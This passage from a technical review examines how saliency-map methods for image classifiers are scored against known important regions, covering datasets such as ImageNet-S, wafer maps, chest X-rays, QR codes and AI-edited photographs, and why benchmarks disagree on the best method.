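In tests using SCNN, the researchers also moved, enlarged, added noise to or removed the rectangle after training, and judged the new maps mainly by eye. When they enlarged the rectangle, six methods still marked the small area where it had been during training: the four fine-grained methods, LayerCAM and Eigen Grad-CAM. The maps of the other seven grew towards the size of the new rectangle. Moving the rectangle or adding noise split the methods in much the same way. When there was no rectangle, the same six still highlighted the empty corner, while most of the others showed random structures. Poly-CAM marked the corner in one example image but not in another.

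Szczepankiewicz and colleagues take this as evidence that the seven methods are biased by the content of the image. Highlighting an empty corner makes sense, because the network recognizes the other class by the missing rectangle. The tests with a moved or enlarged rectangle are harder to interpret. Their scores use the original mask, which assumes that the network still relies on the original corner. But convolutional layers apply the same filters everywhere, so a network trained on a rectangle in one place may also respond to it in another.

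The paper doesn't report whether SCNN still detected the rectangle after the move, so the split shows that the two groups of methods behave differently but not which group is more faithful. If SCNN still detected the rectangle, it must have been using the new location, and the maps that followed the rectangle were right. If it didn't, the maps that stayed in the corner were more plausible.

### The dispute about edge detectors

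In the traffic sign images, guided backpropagation highlighted the rectangle but not the outline of the sign. This surprised Szczepankiewicz and colleagues, because Adebayo and colleagues had compared the method's maps to those of an edge detector in a 2018 paper. They describe that paper as suggesting that all four fine-grained methods act as edge detectors, and write that their own results "support exactly the opposite claim".

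This description is too broad, because the 2018 comparison applied mainly to guided backpropagation and its variants. SmoothGrad maps, for example, changed substantially when Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on shuffled labels.

The 2018 paper does connect plain gradients with edges in one case, a network with a single convolutional layer. The network slides a 3 × 3 filter w over a grey image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results:

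l(x) = Σᵢⱼ ReLU((w ∗ x)ᵢⱼ).

Nine of these units cover each pixel away from the border, and each applies a different filter weight to it. The gradient at the pixel is the sum of the weights for the units that are on. In a smooth area, neighbouring units tend to be all on or all off, so the gradient is the same from one pixel to the next. At an edge, some are on and others off, so the gradient changes and the edge appears in the map. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the convolutional structure itself causes the effect in this network, and say only that a similar principle may apply to deeper ones.

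The traffic sign results are good evidence that guided backpropagation can do more than find edges. A simple edge map would outline the sign but couldn't mark an empty corner. This doesn't contradict the 2018 randomisation test, though. A network trained only to find a green rectangle could have early filters that respond to green and little else. Guided backpropagation would then mark the rectangle even if its maps hardly depended on the later layers, which is the failure found in 2018. Szczepankiewicz and colleagues did not randomise any layers or score an edge map as a control. They also acknowledge that the rectangle's sharp border and unusual colour may have helped methods biased by image content.

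### The reversal on photographs

These are the ResNet-50 scores for the other three datasets:

| Method | Cartoons | Traffic lights | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.533 | 0.530 | 0.549 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.467 | 0.648 | 0.525 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.459 | 0.601 | 0.474 |
| Poly-CAM | 0.330 | 0.319 | 0.551 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.327 | 0.496 | 0.476 |
| LayerCAM | 0.323 | 0.595 | 0.653 |
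| Eigen Grad-CAM | 0.320 | 0.626 | 0.628 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.309 | 0.301 | 0.649 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.308 | 0.301 | 0.650 |
| Smooth Grad-CAM++ | 0.299 | 0.308 | 0.648 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0.295 | 0.475 | 0.611 |
| Fast-CAM | 0.265 | 0.532 | 0.640 |
| Fast-CAM with Grad-CAM++ | 0.263 | 0.531 | 0.641 |

Plain gradients easily beat Grad-CAM on the cartoons, but Grad-CAM was ahead by 0.1 on the photographs. The same reversal occurred on the other two networks. Plain gradients also beat Grad-CAM on the traffic lights on all three networks, though only by 0.389 to 0.380 for VGG16.

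Szczepankiewicz and colleagues favour plain gradients and Guided Grad-CAM in their conclusions, and describe the agreement between Fast-CAM's maps and the expected regions as minimal. The results on the traffic signs and cartoons are consistent with this, but Fast-CAM performed as well as plain gradients on the traffic lights for ResNet-50, and much better than them on the photographs.

The reversal may occur because the networks use the background of the photographs. A faithful map would then mark pixels outside the mask and lose points, while a method that always highlighted the object would score well. Szczepankiewicz and colleagues consider this possible but did not test it, which they could have done by placing the objects on other backgrounds.

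It's hard to answer the question with perturbation scores. *Hidden Monotonicity* used the ImageNet-S mask itself as a saliency map for VGG16, then replaced up to 20% of the pixels, starting with the most salient, and measured the drop in the class score. Higher is supposed to be better, but the mask scored 1.054 and random noise scored 1.585. VGG16 may still use the objects. Replacing random pixels spreads the damage over the whole picture, which may disturb a network more than a hole in one place, and the mask gives no order in which to replace the object's pixels.

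Networks may also use only part of an object. Szczepankiewicz and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises a frog by the shape of its legs. Suppose the frog fills 40% of the picture and the legs fill 10%. A perfectly faithful map marks only the legs, and all the other pixels tie at zero. Rank accuracy still needs the brightest 40% of the pixels, so after the legs it has to take a third of the remaining pixels at random. On average, a third of those are on the rest of the frog. The score is

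(10 + 30 × 30/90) / 40 = 0.5,

which is lower than every feature-map method in the table, even though the map is perfect. Its mass accuracy is 1, because none of its relevance is outside the frog.

The choice of score seems to matter on these photographs. For VGG16, guided backpropagation had a rank accuracy of 0.468 and Grad-CAM++ had 0.631. But on 566 photographs from the same collection, *Hidden Monotonicity* reports a mass accuracy of 0.632 for guided backpropagation and 0.564 for Grad-CAM++. Guided backpropagation also scored higher in the pointing game, with 0.883 to 0.827. The comparison is imperfect because *Hidden Monotonicity* picked the best layer for guided backpropagation using 50 other photographs. Still, this result and the frog example suggest that the fine-grained methods scored badly partly because rank accuracy requires a map to fill the whole object.

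### Large objects and coarse maps

The objects in the photographs are also large, although Gao and colleagues describe most objects in the full ImageNet-S collection as relatively small. In the 566 photographs from the 50-class version, random maps had on average 42.5% of their relevance inside the mask, so rank accuracy has a chance level of about 0.43. Correcting for chance lowers ResNet-50's scores from 0.549 to 0.22 for plain gradients, from 0.649 to 0.39 for Grad-CAM, and from 0.474 to 0.09 for guided backpropagation. On VGG16, Eigen-CAM and Eigen Grad-CAM scored little more than half the chance level, which fits the suggestion that their maps were inverted, because a method that had only failed to find the object would score about 0.43.

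The chance level can't explain the reversal by itself, because it is the same for every method and correcting for it leaves their order unchanged. But it does affect how each method's scores compare between the cartoons and the photographs. Plain gradients had about the same raw score on both. The paper doesn't give the size of the cartoon eyes, but if they fill 5% of a drawing, the corrected score for plain gradients falls from 0.51 on the cartoons to 0.22 on the photographs, while Grad-CAM's rises from 0.27 to 0.39.

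Position probably matters as well. Gao and colleagues overlaid the masks and found that the objects tend to be in the centre of the picture. A central blob would therefore score above 0.43, perhaps well above, without using a network, but neither Szczepankiewicz and colleagues nor *Hidden Monotonicity* included this control.

Small objects put methods with coarse maps at a disadvantage. Suppose a Grad-CAM map for ResNet-50 has exactly the right shape but is half a cell, or 16 pixels, too far to the left. If the object is a square 128 pixels wide, 7/8 of the highlighted area still lies in the mask. If the square is 32 pixels wide, only half does. Cartoon eyes are much closer in size to the small square, and the objects in the photographs are closer to the large one.

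Several results support this explanation. In the CLEVR-XAI scenes, Grad-CAM's rank accuracy more than tripled when Arras and colleagues kept only large objects, while LRP's hardly changed. VGG16's last convolutional layer normally has a grid twice as fine as ResNet-50's, and Grad-CAM did much better on the cartoons with VGG16, scoring 0.538 compared with 0.309 on ResNet-50. The gap between Grad-CAM and plain gradients was also smaller with VGG16, at 0.10 compared with 0.22.

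Coarseness explains only some of these results. Poly-CAM adds detail from early layers, but with ResNet-50 it did barely better than Grad-CAM on the cartoons. Eigen Grad-CAM usually works on the same coarse layer as Grad-CAM, but it scored more than twice as high on the traffic lights.

Blurring the fine-grained maps of the photographs would be a useful test. If plain gradients then caught up with Grad-CAM, the smoothness of Grad-CAM's maps would explain its lead, and there would be no reason to think it had identified the deciding pixels better. Rao and colleagues found in their mosaic tests that blurring helped mainly in networks without batch normalisation. It didn't help gradient times input on ResNet-18, which has batch normalisation. They think blurring works because it sums the effect of a small neighbourhood and reduces noise. But it also lowered scores on DiFull, where it spread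 relevance into photographs that could not have affected the output.

Object size, the scoring rule and coarse maps could together produce much of the reversal even if the networks relied only on the objects. It is impossible to say how much each contributes, because the datasets also differ in number of classes, and the networks differ in training and accuracy. ResNet-50 misclassifies about a quarter of ImageNet photographs. Arras and colleagues left out wrong answers in CLEVR-XAI, but Szczepankiewicz and colleagues do not mention leaving out misclassified photographs.

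### ImageNet-S as a test set

Szczepankiewicz and colleagues conclude that a complex collection like ImageNet-S has too many unknowns to serve as a test set. They recommend simple images with a controlled background, such as the cartoons and the traffic lights. This is sound advice if the goal is to measure fidelity. The reversal alone doesn't prove that the photographs give the wrong ranking, because a method can be good at finding small marks and poor at explaining a network with many classes. But the masks provide no way to tell whether that difference or an error in the ground truth caused the reversal.

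Researchers have continued to use the collection. *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations* (2025) compares new methods with Grad-CAM and RISE on the same 752 photographs, again with ResNet-50. *Hidden Monotonicity* uses the masks to compute both of its location scores. In *ShapBPT* (2026), Rashid, Amparore and colleagues use the masks to test a version of SHAP that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour. They run the test on a ResNet-50 and two vision transformers.

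Rashid and colleagues accept that a network may not rely on the outlined object, but wrongly argue that this should not bias the comparison because the conditions are the same for every method. In the frog example, if a network uses only the legs, a method that correctly marks them gets a rank accuracy of 0.5, and a method that marks the whole frog gets 1. IoU has the same bias, and particularly favours methods that follow the borders of objects, which ShapBPT's grouping of pixels is meant to do.

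They also asked 20 people to rank four maps of the same photograph by how much each helped them understand the network's prediction. ShapBPT came first in 51% of the rankings, Grad-CAM in 33%, LIME in 10% and the standard version of SHAP in 6%. People's preference for maps that follow the object is evidence that those maps are plausible, which the hand-drawn masks also measure, but it can't confirm that the maps are faithful.

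Another of their experiments uses the ImageNet-S masks in a way that avoids the problem. Rashid and colleagues replaced the network with the formula

v(S) = |S ∩ G| / |G|,

where S is the set of visible pixels and G is the mask. The output is simply the share of the object that is visible, so every pixel of the object matters equally and the background doesn't matter at all. The mask is therefore the correct map by definition. But the formula has no layers, so Grad-CAM and its relatives can't be part of the test, and a good score doesn't show that a method would be right about a trained network.

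## Images whose important region is known from an outside source

Outlines like those in ImageNet-S record where people see an object. Some images come with a better source, such as a pass or fail result for every chip on a silicon wafer, or the original of an edited photograph. Researchers can then check the location without relying on human judgment. But when the task and classifier weren't designed for the test, researchers can't control whether the region is the only clue to the label or whether the classifier uses it, even if they are certain of the location.

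### Failed chips on a wafer

Factories make computer chips on round silicon wafers. A wafer map is a small picture of one wafer that shows which chips passed and which failed. Engineers care about the pattern because a ring of failures at the edge suggests a different production fault than a scratch does.

Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, trained four kinds of network to recognise eight such patterns, plus a class for wafers without one. People had chosen the class of each of the 172,950 wafer maps. All wafers from one production lot went into the same part of the data, so a network couldn't do well on the test by recognising a lot. The researchers trained three copies of each network, made saliency maps for 198 test images per copy, and calculated the rank correlation between each map and the failed chips:

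| Network | Saliency method | Average accuracy per class | Correlation with failed chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | Grad-CAM | 90.1% | 0.015 |
| ResNet-18 with added attention modules | Grad-CAM | 90.1% | 0.037 |
| Swin transformer | Grad-CAM | 82.2% | 0.042 |
| Vision transformer | Attention rollout | 79.9% | 0.318 |

Attention rollout works only on transformers. It estimates how much each image patch contributes to the final answer by multiplying together, layer by layer, the weights that determine how much patches influence each other. Only the vision transformer has a score for this method, so the table can't show whether the higher correlation comes from the network or the method.

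The resolution of the Grad-CAM maps probably matters a lot. The images are only 64 pixels wide, and the last stage of the Swin transformer has a grid of 2 × 2 cells, so Grad-CAM can do little more than compare the four quarters of the wafer. On the ResNet, it produced nearly the same blob in the upper left for all nine classes. Maps like these cannot trace a ring or a scratch. The vision transformer divides the image into 16 × 16 patches, which is fine enough to show both.

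The correlation also has a low ceiling. Suppose failed chips cover a fraction p of the picture, and a map ranks every one of them above every other pixel, with no ties. The rank correlation is then

√(3p(1 − p)),

which is 0.52 if p is 0.1. A score of 0.318 may therefore be better than it looks. The three scores near zero are poor under any reading.

The pass or fail results establish where the failed chips are, though Jia and colleagues don't describe how the factory tested them. The results don't show which failures belong to the pattern, since a wafer with a ring may also have stray failures elsewhere. A network could also recognise the donut class by the working chips in the hole, and a faithful map would then lose points for marking those chips.

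The researchers calculated deletion scores to find out which pixels the networks used, replacing the highlighted pixels with the background value. Lower scores are better. Grad-CAM scored between 0.43 and 0.53 on its three networks, about the same as removing pixels in random order. Attention rollout scored 0.21. RISE scored between 0.09 and 0.13 on all four networks, so each network depended heavily on certain pixels, and Grad-CAM had missed them. Jia and colleagues don't report how well the RISE maps matched the failed chips, which would have shown whether the networks depended on the pixels for those chips.

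Grad-CAM on the vision transformer scored 0.49 on this test, no better than random order. This suggests that much of the difference comes from the method rather than the network, at least when pixels are removed by setting them to the background value. When the researchers blurred the pixels instead, attention rollout scored 0.69 and fell behind Grad-CAM on the ResNet, which scored 0.56. They suggest that blurring a compact cluster of failures leaves enough of it visible for the network to recognise. They also say that the correlation with failed chips measures only alignment and doesn't show what caused the network's answer.

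### Outlines drawn by experts

In CheXlocalize, a 2022 benchmark of chest X-rays, two radiologists outlined ten findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, in a test set of 668 X-rays. Three other radiologists independently outlined the same findings. Comparing the two sets of outlines gives a human score, which shows how well a saliency map could reasonably be expected to do.

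The benchmark compared seven saliency methods on networks that detect these findings. Grad-CAM on a DenseNet121 generally scored best. Its IoU was on average 24% below the human score, and its pointing game score was 29% below. The gap was widest for lung lesions, where its IoU was 76% lower. These scores leave out findings that the network missed.

For two findings, however, Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than the radiologists. One was consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, where its score was more than twice theirs. This is probably because the two groups of radiologists drew the borders in different places, since a coarse heatmap from a network trained without location labels is unlikely to have found the disease better than three specialists. Even for an enlarged heart, the finding they agreed on most, the average IoU between the groups was only 0.72. Expert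 outlines therefore leave some doubt about where the disease is, which a biopsy or a more detailed scan might settle for some diseases.

The result for medical devices shows why the classifier's accuracy doesn't help much in explaining a poor saliency map. Given a random X-ray with a tube, pacemaker or similar device and a random one without, the network would give the first a higher score 97% of the time. Yet the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on a device in only 36% of cases. The maps have 14 × 14 cells, so they may be too coarse for a thin tube. The network could also be using something else, such as heart monitor wires or stickers on the skin, which the radiologists were told not to mark and which patients with tubes may often have too. The researchers concluded that they couldn't tell whether a map's poor score came from the network, the saliency method or both.

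Scores on CheXlocalize were lower for small findings and for long or irregular ones. Results from a newer method suggest that much of this difference comes from the low resolution of the maps. In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) combine maps from several layers of a network and test them on images of brain tumours and everyday photographs. They expected the finer layers to help most when the target covers only a few cells of the coarse map. Combining layers raised the pointing game score by 21 percentage points for the smallest objects and by 1 point for the largest.

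Such a gain helps a doctor find a tumour, but it is weaker evidence that the maps describe the network's reasoning more accurately. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues acknowledge that annotations mark the target's location rather than the evidence a model uses, so they also report deletion and insertion scores.

The two kinds of score can conflict. In a second experiment, Jia and colleagues trained networks to separate good products from defective ones, using photographs of carpets, metal nuts, transistors and other objects in which annotators had marked the defects. Attention rollout on a vision transformer overlapped the defects best, with an IoU of 0.244, while Grad-CAM on the other three networks scored between 0.102 and 0.141. But when the researchers deleted the highlighted pixels, attention rollout had the worst (highest) score of the four, 0.770 compared with 0.413 to 0.671.

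Both measurements have faults that limit what we can conclude from this conflict. The IoU calculation cut each map at its median value, so about half the picture always counted as highlighted. Even a perfect map of a defect that fills 5% of the photograph could score no more than 0.05/0.5, or 0.10. In the deletion test, blank pixels in the middle of a carpet may themselves look like damage, so a network could keep classifying the image as defective no matter how well the map had found the original flaw.

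### Brain scans with enlarged ventricles

Researchers can avoid drawing outlines by changing a medical scan themselves. Guo, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024), in *Anatomic Interpretability in Neuroimage Deep Learning*, did this with networks that estimate a person's age from a three-dimensional brain MRI. The ventricles, fluid-filled spaces inside the brain, grow as people get older. The researchers exaggerated this growth in 3,027 scans by an amount that depended on the person's age.

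The change affects only white matter voxels (three-dimensional pixels) that touch the ventricles, giving them the brightness of ventricle fluid. None of these voxels change in the youngest 5% of people, and all of them change in the oldest 5%. In between, a coefficient that rises with age sets the share, so a person with a coefficient of 0.8 has a random 80% of them changed. The ground truth is the difference between the altered and original scans, averaged over everyone. It shows where the change usually occurs, but not exactly which voxels changed in any one person.

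Guo and colleagues trained one network on the altered scans and another on the originals of the same people. They used seven methods to make saliency maps for 370 other people, and compared the maps with the ground truth using five similarity measures, including correlation and SIM. Integrated gradients did best overall. Plain gradients, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM placed relevance outside the brain, which the researchers call undesirable.

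That criticism depends partly on how each method is calculated. Software had removed the skull from the scans, leaving values of zero around the brain. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero and gradient times input always assign zero to the voxels there, and masked gradient erases everything outside the brain by design. A plain gradient outside the brain measures how the estimate would change if tissue appeared there. A network that uses the brain's size or shape should respond to that change, so marking those voxels is not necessarily a mistake.

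A baseline of zero can also put integrated gradients at a disadvantage, because ventricle fluid is dark on this type of scan. This makes the method's success at finding enlarged ventricles more impressive.

The artificial growth of the ventricles is a strong clue to age, but the scans also contain natural signs of ageing, including the ventricles' natural growth, a smaller hippocampus and wider grooves on the brain's surface. A network could therefore estimate age fairly well while making limited use of the added growth. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem in their bird photographs by reassigning the labels at random, so that only the planted feature was useful.

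Comparing the two networks helps somewhat. If a method highlights the edges of the ventricles much more for the network trained on altered scans, the training data are a likely reason. A more direct check is to enlarge the ventricles in a new scan and see whether the estimated age goes up, and by how much.

### The parts of a QR code

For some objects, a technical standard specifies the important parts and their positions. A QR code has large square patterns in three corners, called finder patterns, that let a scanner locate the code. Two lines of alternating black and white squares, called timing lines, show the spacing of the grid. In *CAMBENCH-QR*, Chakraborty, Dasgupta and Chaurasia (2025) generated QR codes with exact masks for these parts and trained networks that distinguished the codes from other patterns, such as checkerboards, with close to 100% accuracy.

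A scanner needs the finder patterns, but a classifier doesn't have to decode anything. It might recognise a QR code from a single corner or from the irregular texture of the small squares, and it could reach nearly perfect accuracy in any of these ways. So although the standard specifies where the parts of the code are, the network may not use them.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested whether maps from three relatives of Grad-CAM (LayerCAM, Eigen Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM) are faithful. They covered the finder patterns or the timing lines and measured how far the score for "QR code" fell. If the maps were faithful, the score should tend to fall further in images where the covered part had more relevance. The rank correlations between relevance and score drop were only 0.16 to 0.33. These are weak, although a correlation can also be low because the images are so alike that neither quantity varies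 much.

The benchmark also reports what share of the relevance falls on the finder patterns, but it gives no trivial control for comparison. The smallest standard QR code is a grid of 21 × 21 squares, and its three finder patterns, each 7 × 7 squares, fill a third of it. A map that spread its relevance evenly over such a code would score 0.33. For the ResNet-50 with only its final step trained on QR codes, the three methods scored 0.14 to 0.27. An evenly spread map would score lower on a larger code, so it is hard to say whether these scores are good.

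Chakraborty and colleagues tried to improve a network's maps by adding a training penalty for any Grad-CAM relevance outside the code. Relevance outside the code fell for all three methods. But their correlations, which measure how well the maps predict which parts mattered, were lower in five of six comparisons with networks trained without the penalty. They nonetheless write that the change strengthens the link between the maps and the causes of the network's answers.

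The size of the improvement is also uncertain. For the ResNet-50 trained without the penalty, the share of relevance outside the code is 1% to 6% in one set of results and 20% in another.

### Photographs edited by AI tools

Comparing an edited photograph with its original shows more directly what changed. Kuturin and colleagues used 368 pairs of original and edited photographs in their study of a detector of AI-generated images, in which a central blob and an edge map were hard to beat. Online shops rely on customers' photographs when they approve refunds, and the researchers wanted to know whether a saliency map could serve as evidence that a photograph was fake.

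Each mask marks the region that a tool had instructions to change. Kuturin and colleagues compared the pixels before and after to see where the changes really were:

| Editing tool | Photographs | Median share of the changed area outside the mask |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-image-2 | 183 | 34.5% |
| FLUX | 135 | 1.14% |
| Bria | 50 | 0.19% |

In 37 photographs, most of the change was outside the mask, and in 15 the tool redrew the whole picture. The masks from FLUX and Bria are good records of the edit, but with gpt-image-2, a map could lose points for correctly highlighting an altered wall behind the new object.

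This affects one of the more encouraging results. The researchers' own best method for locating edits, a combined map built from small connected regions, clearly beat the central blob only on small edits. In the full set, 78 of the 101 small edits came from gpt-image-2, the tool with the least reliable masks. The photographs also vary less than their number suggests, since the 368 edits use only 217 scenes.

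A second check found that the scoring code misplaced the maps. The detector receives only the central square of each photograph, but the code had stretched the maps over the entire photograph. Correcting this raised the average precision of the combined map from 0.398 to 0.489. Even a random map improved, from 0.131 to 0.175, because the corrected code no longer placed relevance in areas the detector never receives.

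Knowing exactly which pixels changed still doesn't show what the detector used. The first version of this detector relied mostly on traces of file compression. Kuturin and colleagues had trained it on real photographs and entirely generated ones, and the real ones were in a different file format. Its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.9999, where 1 is perfect, but this fell to 0.7254 when they converted the generated images to the format of the real ones.

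They then retrained the detector with the generated images converted, and it learned to respond to the conversion software. It gave generated images in their original format a median probability of 0.0004 of being fake. The detector worked reasonably well on files in their original format, with an average score of 0.892, only when they saved real and generated images in the same way. Even then, a third of the images in one test switched between "real" and "fake" under at least one of eight ways of saving the file.

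Compression leaves traces throughout an image. If a detector classifies an edited photograph as fake because of those traces, a faithful saliency map need not concentrate on the edited object.

### The same maps on a better detector

Kuturin and colleagues also scored the maps on two versions of the detector by measuring the average drop in its output when they blurred the highlighted regions. The earlier version classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and no map did measurably better than a random one on it. Its output was nearly always a firm "real", which left little for a map to explain. RISE, which identifies regions that raise the detector's score, returned maps with no positive relevance for exactly those 96 photographs.

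On the final version, 12 of 17 maps beat the random map. Two of the 17 were the central blob and the edge map, and neither of them did. The other three failures were all relatives of Grad-CAM. Some of the results on 200 edited photographs were:

| Map | Extra drop compared with a random map | Average precision for the edited region |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.176 | 0.256 |
| Attention rollout | 0.159 | 0.360 |
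| Combined map of regions | 0.155 | 0.466 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.119 | 0.180 |
| Pooling decomposition | 0.045 | 0.138 |
| Central blob | 0.037 (could be chance) | 0.462 |
| Random | 0 | 0.170 |

Pooling decomposition, another of the researchers' own methods, measures how much each patch contributes when the network merges its patches into one summary. The regions it marked affected the output somewhat more than random ones, but it located the edit worse than chance. The central blob did the opposite. The regions marked by occlusion had one of the largest effects on the output, but occlusion was mediocre at finding the edit. So how well a method located the edit was a poor guide to whether the detector responded to the regions the method marked.

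The 12 successes are weaker evidence than they seem because they are measured against a random map, and even the central blob had a slightly higher average drop than random. Pooling decomposition beat the blob by only 0.008. Blurring also gives occlusion an advantage, because occlusion produces its map in a similar way. On the earlier detector, replacing regions with an average colour instead of a blur changed the average results of the region-based methods from worse than random to better than random, although none of these differences was large enough to rule out chance.

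The researchers also tested 60 entirely generated images, which have no edited region to locate. On these images, eight of the 17 maps beat the random map, and the central blob did worse than random. The blob evidently succeeded at locating edits because people tend to place them near the center.

Even the better detector recognised only 75 of the 200 edited photographs as fake. It classified the other 125 as real, so a map that highlights the edit in one of those may be marking a region that had little influence on the answer. The main location scores include all 200. Kuturin and colleagues published a second set in which every missed photograph counts as zero, which lowers the combined map to 0.200 and the central blob to 0.175. Dividing both by 75/200 gives the averages for the recognised photographs alone, about 0.53 for the combined map and 0.47 for the blob. The combined map may therefore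 have a real lead on the photographs the detector recognised as fake, but there is no published confidence interval for that comparison.

Even when the detector correctly labels an edited photograph "fake", the edit may not be the reason, because the detector is sensitive to compression. To check, someone could paste the original pixels back into the edited region, save the file in the same way as before, and see whether the detector changes its answer to "real". Lin and colleagues did much the same when they filled in hidden triggers with the original pixels. Photographs that pass this check would have both a verified edit and evidence that the detector relied on it, so their saliency maps would be worth scoring against the pixels that changed.

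## Whether different tests agree on the best method

In February 2026, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues published a review of 16 image benchmarks that together had tested 32 explanation methods. The best method differed from benchmark to benchmark. For example, LRP came first on the rendered scenes of CLEVR-XAI, Grad-CAM on objects pasted into scenes, and a gradient-based version of SHAP on bird photographs with planted features. Most of the benchmark papers did not discuss earlier benchmarks, so the disagreement had gone largely unnoticed.

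### Why the winners are hard to compare

The benchmarks disagree partly because they rarely tested the same methods. The average benchmark covered about eight of the 32 methods. Integrated gradients and Grad-CAM each appeared in 11 benchmarks, while 13 methods appeared in only one each.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also noticed that some methods never ranked first, and suggest that these may be unreliable. Never ranking first is weak evidence of unreliability if a method was tested only once. Even if a method of average quality were compared with seven others in each of eight tests, it would have about a one-in-three chance, (7/8)⁸, of never ranking first.

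The review classifies the benchmarks by seven features of their design. The main counts are:

| Feature | Number of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Type of image | 5 real, 11 drawn, rendered or composite |
| Position of the deciding object | 10 free, 6 fixed |
| Form of the ground truth | 12 yes-or-no masks, 3 signs or exact values, 1 ranking |
| Score | 13 overlap with a region, 3 other |
| Can researchers rebuild it with their own images? | 5 yes, 11 no |

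These features tend to occur together. All five benchmarks that researchers can rebuild with their own images place pictures in a fixed layout, usually a mosaic. None of the ten with freely placed objects uses real images, according to the review. But that finding depends on the review's definition of "real", which includes handwritten digits stacked next to a meaningless pattern but excludes photographed dogs pasted into photographed bedrooms.

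Benchmarks differ in several ways at once, so a list of the best method on each one can't explain why they disagree. When a mosaic benchmark and a benchmark of drawn shapes favour different methods, for example, the cause could be the images, the layout, the background or some combination of these. The review also leaves out several designs, including XAI-TRIS and AttributionLab.

### What can change the winner

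A different scoring rule is enough. In the September 2026 test with bird silhouettes by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, LIME came last of six methods on SIM but first at separating relevant from irrelevant areas, although both scores used the same maps and the same ground truth. It also came first on a third score, the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL = Σᵢ Gᵢ log(Gᵢ / Mᵢ),

where the map M and the ground truth G are both scaled to sum to 1, and lower is better. LIME scored 1.22, KernelSHAP 1.55 and the other four methods about 1.9.

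SIM and KL can disagree about which map is better. Suppose a bird's tail should get 0.9 of the relevance and its beak 0.1. A map that gives all the relevance to the tail has a SIM of 0.9, while a map that gives half to each has a SIM of only 0.6. But KL divides by the map's value, so the first map's zero on the beak makes its KL infinite (or very large, if the software adds a small constant), while the second map's KL is just 0.37. KL therefore favours methods that spread relevance over the whole object, as LIME tends to do.

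The best method can also depend on the network. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) used mosaics of ImageNet photographs and measured what share of each map's positive relevance fell on photographs of the requested class. LIME had the highest average for a ResNet-50 but only the fifth highest for VGG11, a smaller network, where Grad-CAM came first. VGG11 was also a worse classifier. Its top answer was the requested class for 35% of the mosaics, compared with 63% for ResNet-50, so some of the misplaced relevance in its maps may come from its classification errors rather than from the saliency methods.

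Settings affect a method's score because the same name can cover quite different calculations. In the test with silhouettes, LIME used 1,500 altered copies of each image and KernelSHAP used 25, so comparing their scores partly compares how much computation each one used. In AttributionLab, integrated gradients passed or failed depending on the baseline. Some differences between methods nearly vanished when Rao and colleagues applied every method at the same layer.

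The effect of the task is the hardest to isolate, because a new task usually requires a newly trained network. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also tested explanations of time series and tables of numbers, and found a different best method for each kind of data. But only LIME and KernelSHAP were tested on all three kinds. On SIM, KernelSHAP scored slightly higher for images and tables, while LIME scored far higher for time series (0.442 to 0.007). This reversal may come from how KernelSHAP was set up, since it treated each of up to 1,251 moments in a series as a separate feature.

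Nobody has varied the task, network, scoring rule and settings one at a time across these benchmarks, so how much each contributes to the disagreement is unknown. Still, a method's rank in a published benchmark is a poor guide to how well it will work on a different network, even with similar images.

### Whether perturbation scores predict ground-truth results

Most people explaining a classifier of real photographs have no ground truth, so they rely on perturbation scores. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi and colleagues (May 2026) tested whether such scores favour the same maps as a ground-truth score does. They ran ten saliency methods on their images of shapes against crowded backgrounds, using four networks: ResNet-18, VGG11, a Swin transformer and ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network. The ground-truth score was the cosine similarity between each map and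 a mask of the shape. They repeated the comparison on FunnyBirds, using that benchmark's own overall score.

The worst predictor on both datasets was Average Drop, a widely used score. It multiplies every pixel of the image by its value in the map, scaled from 0 to 1, so that only the highlighted regions stay fully visible. It then measures the loss in the class score:

AD = max(0, f(x) − f(x ⊙ M)) / f(x),

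where x ⊙ M is the masked image and lower is better. (The paper divides by the score of the masked image instead, which looks like a misprint because the result could then exceed 1.) A map with the value 1 everywhere leaves the image unchanged, so it gets a perfect score of 0 without explaining anything.

An existing composite score called ADCC was meant to prevent this. It combines Average Drop with complexity, which is the average value of the map, and coherency, which is the correlation between the map and a new map made from the masked image:

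ADCC = 3 / [1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/(1 − AD)].

The map of ones scores badly on ADCC because its complexity is 1, but Domeniconi and colleagues found another meaningless map that scores well. Their "HalfCAM" has the value 0.5 everywhere, apart from one pixel at 0 and one at 1. It only fades the image, which a network can often still recognise. If the two pixels stay in the same place, coherency is 1. Complexity is 0.5, and if fading the image lowers the class score by a tenth, ADCC is 3/(1 + 2 + 1/0.9), or 0.73. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, HalfCAM's scores on both Average Drop and ADCC were comparable to those of real saliency methods.

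A metric called ROAD (Remove and Debias) correctly gave HalfCAM a low score. ROAD removes pixels in two orders, most relevant first and least relevant first, and measures the difference in the network's confidence. To avoid unnatural patches, it fills the gaps with values blended from the surrounding pixels. HalfCAM gives nearly every pixel the same value, so both orders are mostly arbitrary and the difference is small.

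Domeniconi and colleagues then replaced Average Drop with ROAD in the ADCC formula and called the result ARCC. On the images of shapes, ARCC had the highest correlation with the ground-truth score. On FunnyBirds, it was statistically no better than ROAD alone.

The lead on shapes may partly reflect how the test was built. Many of the shapes are small, and cosine similarity penalises relevance spread across the background. ARCC rewards compact maps through its complexity term, while ROAD depends only on how the map ranks the pixels. When the researchers brightened the dim parts of one map without changing that ranking, ROAD stayed at 0.71 and ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63. A compact map is a good sign when the known answer is a small shape, but a network that relies on a whole landscape should have a broad map.

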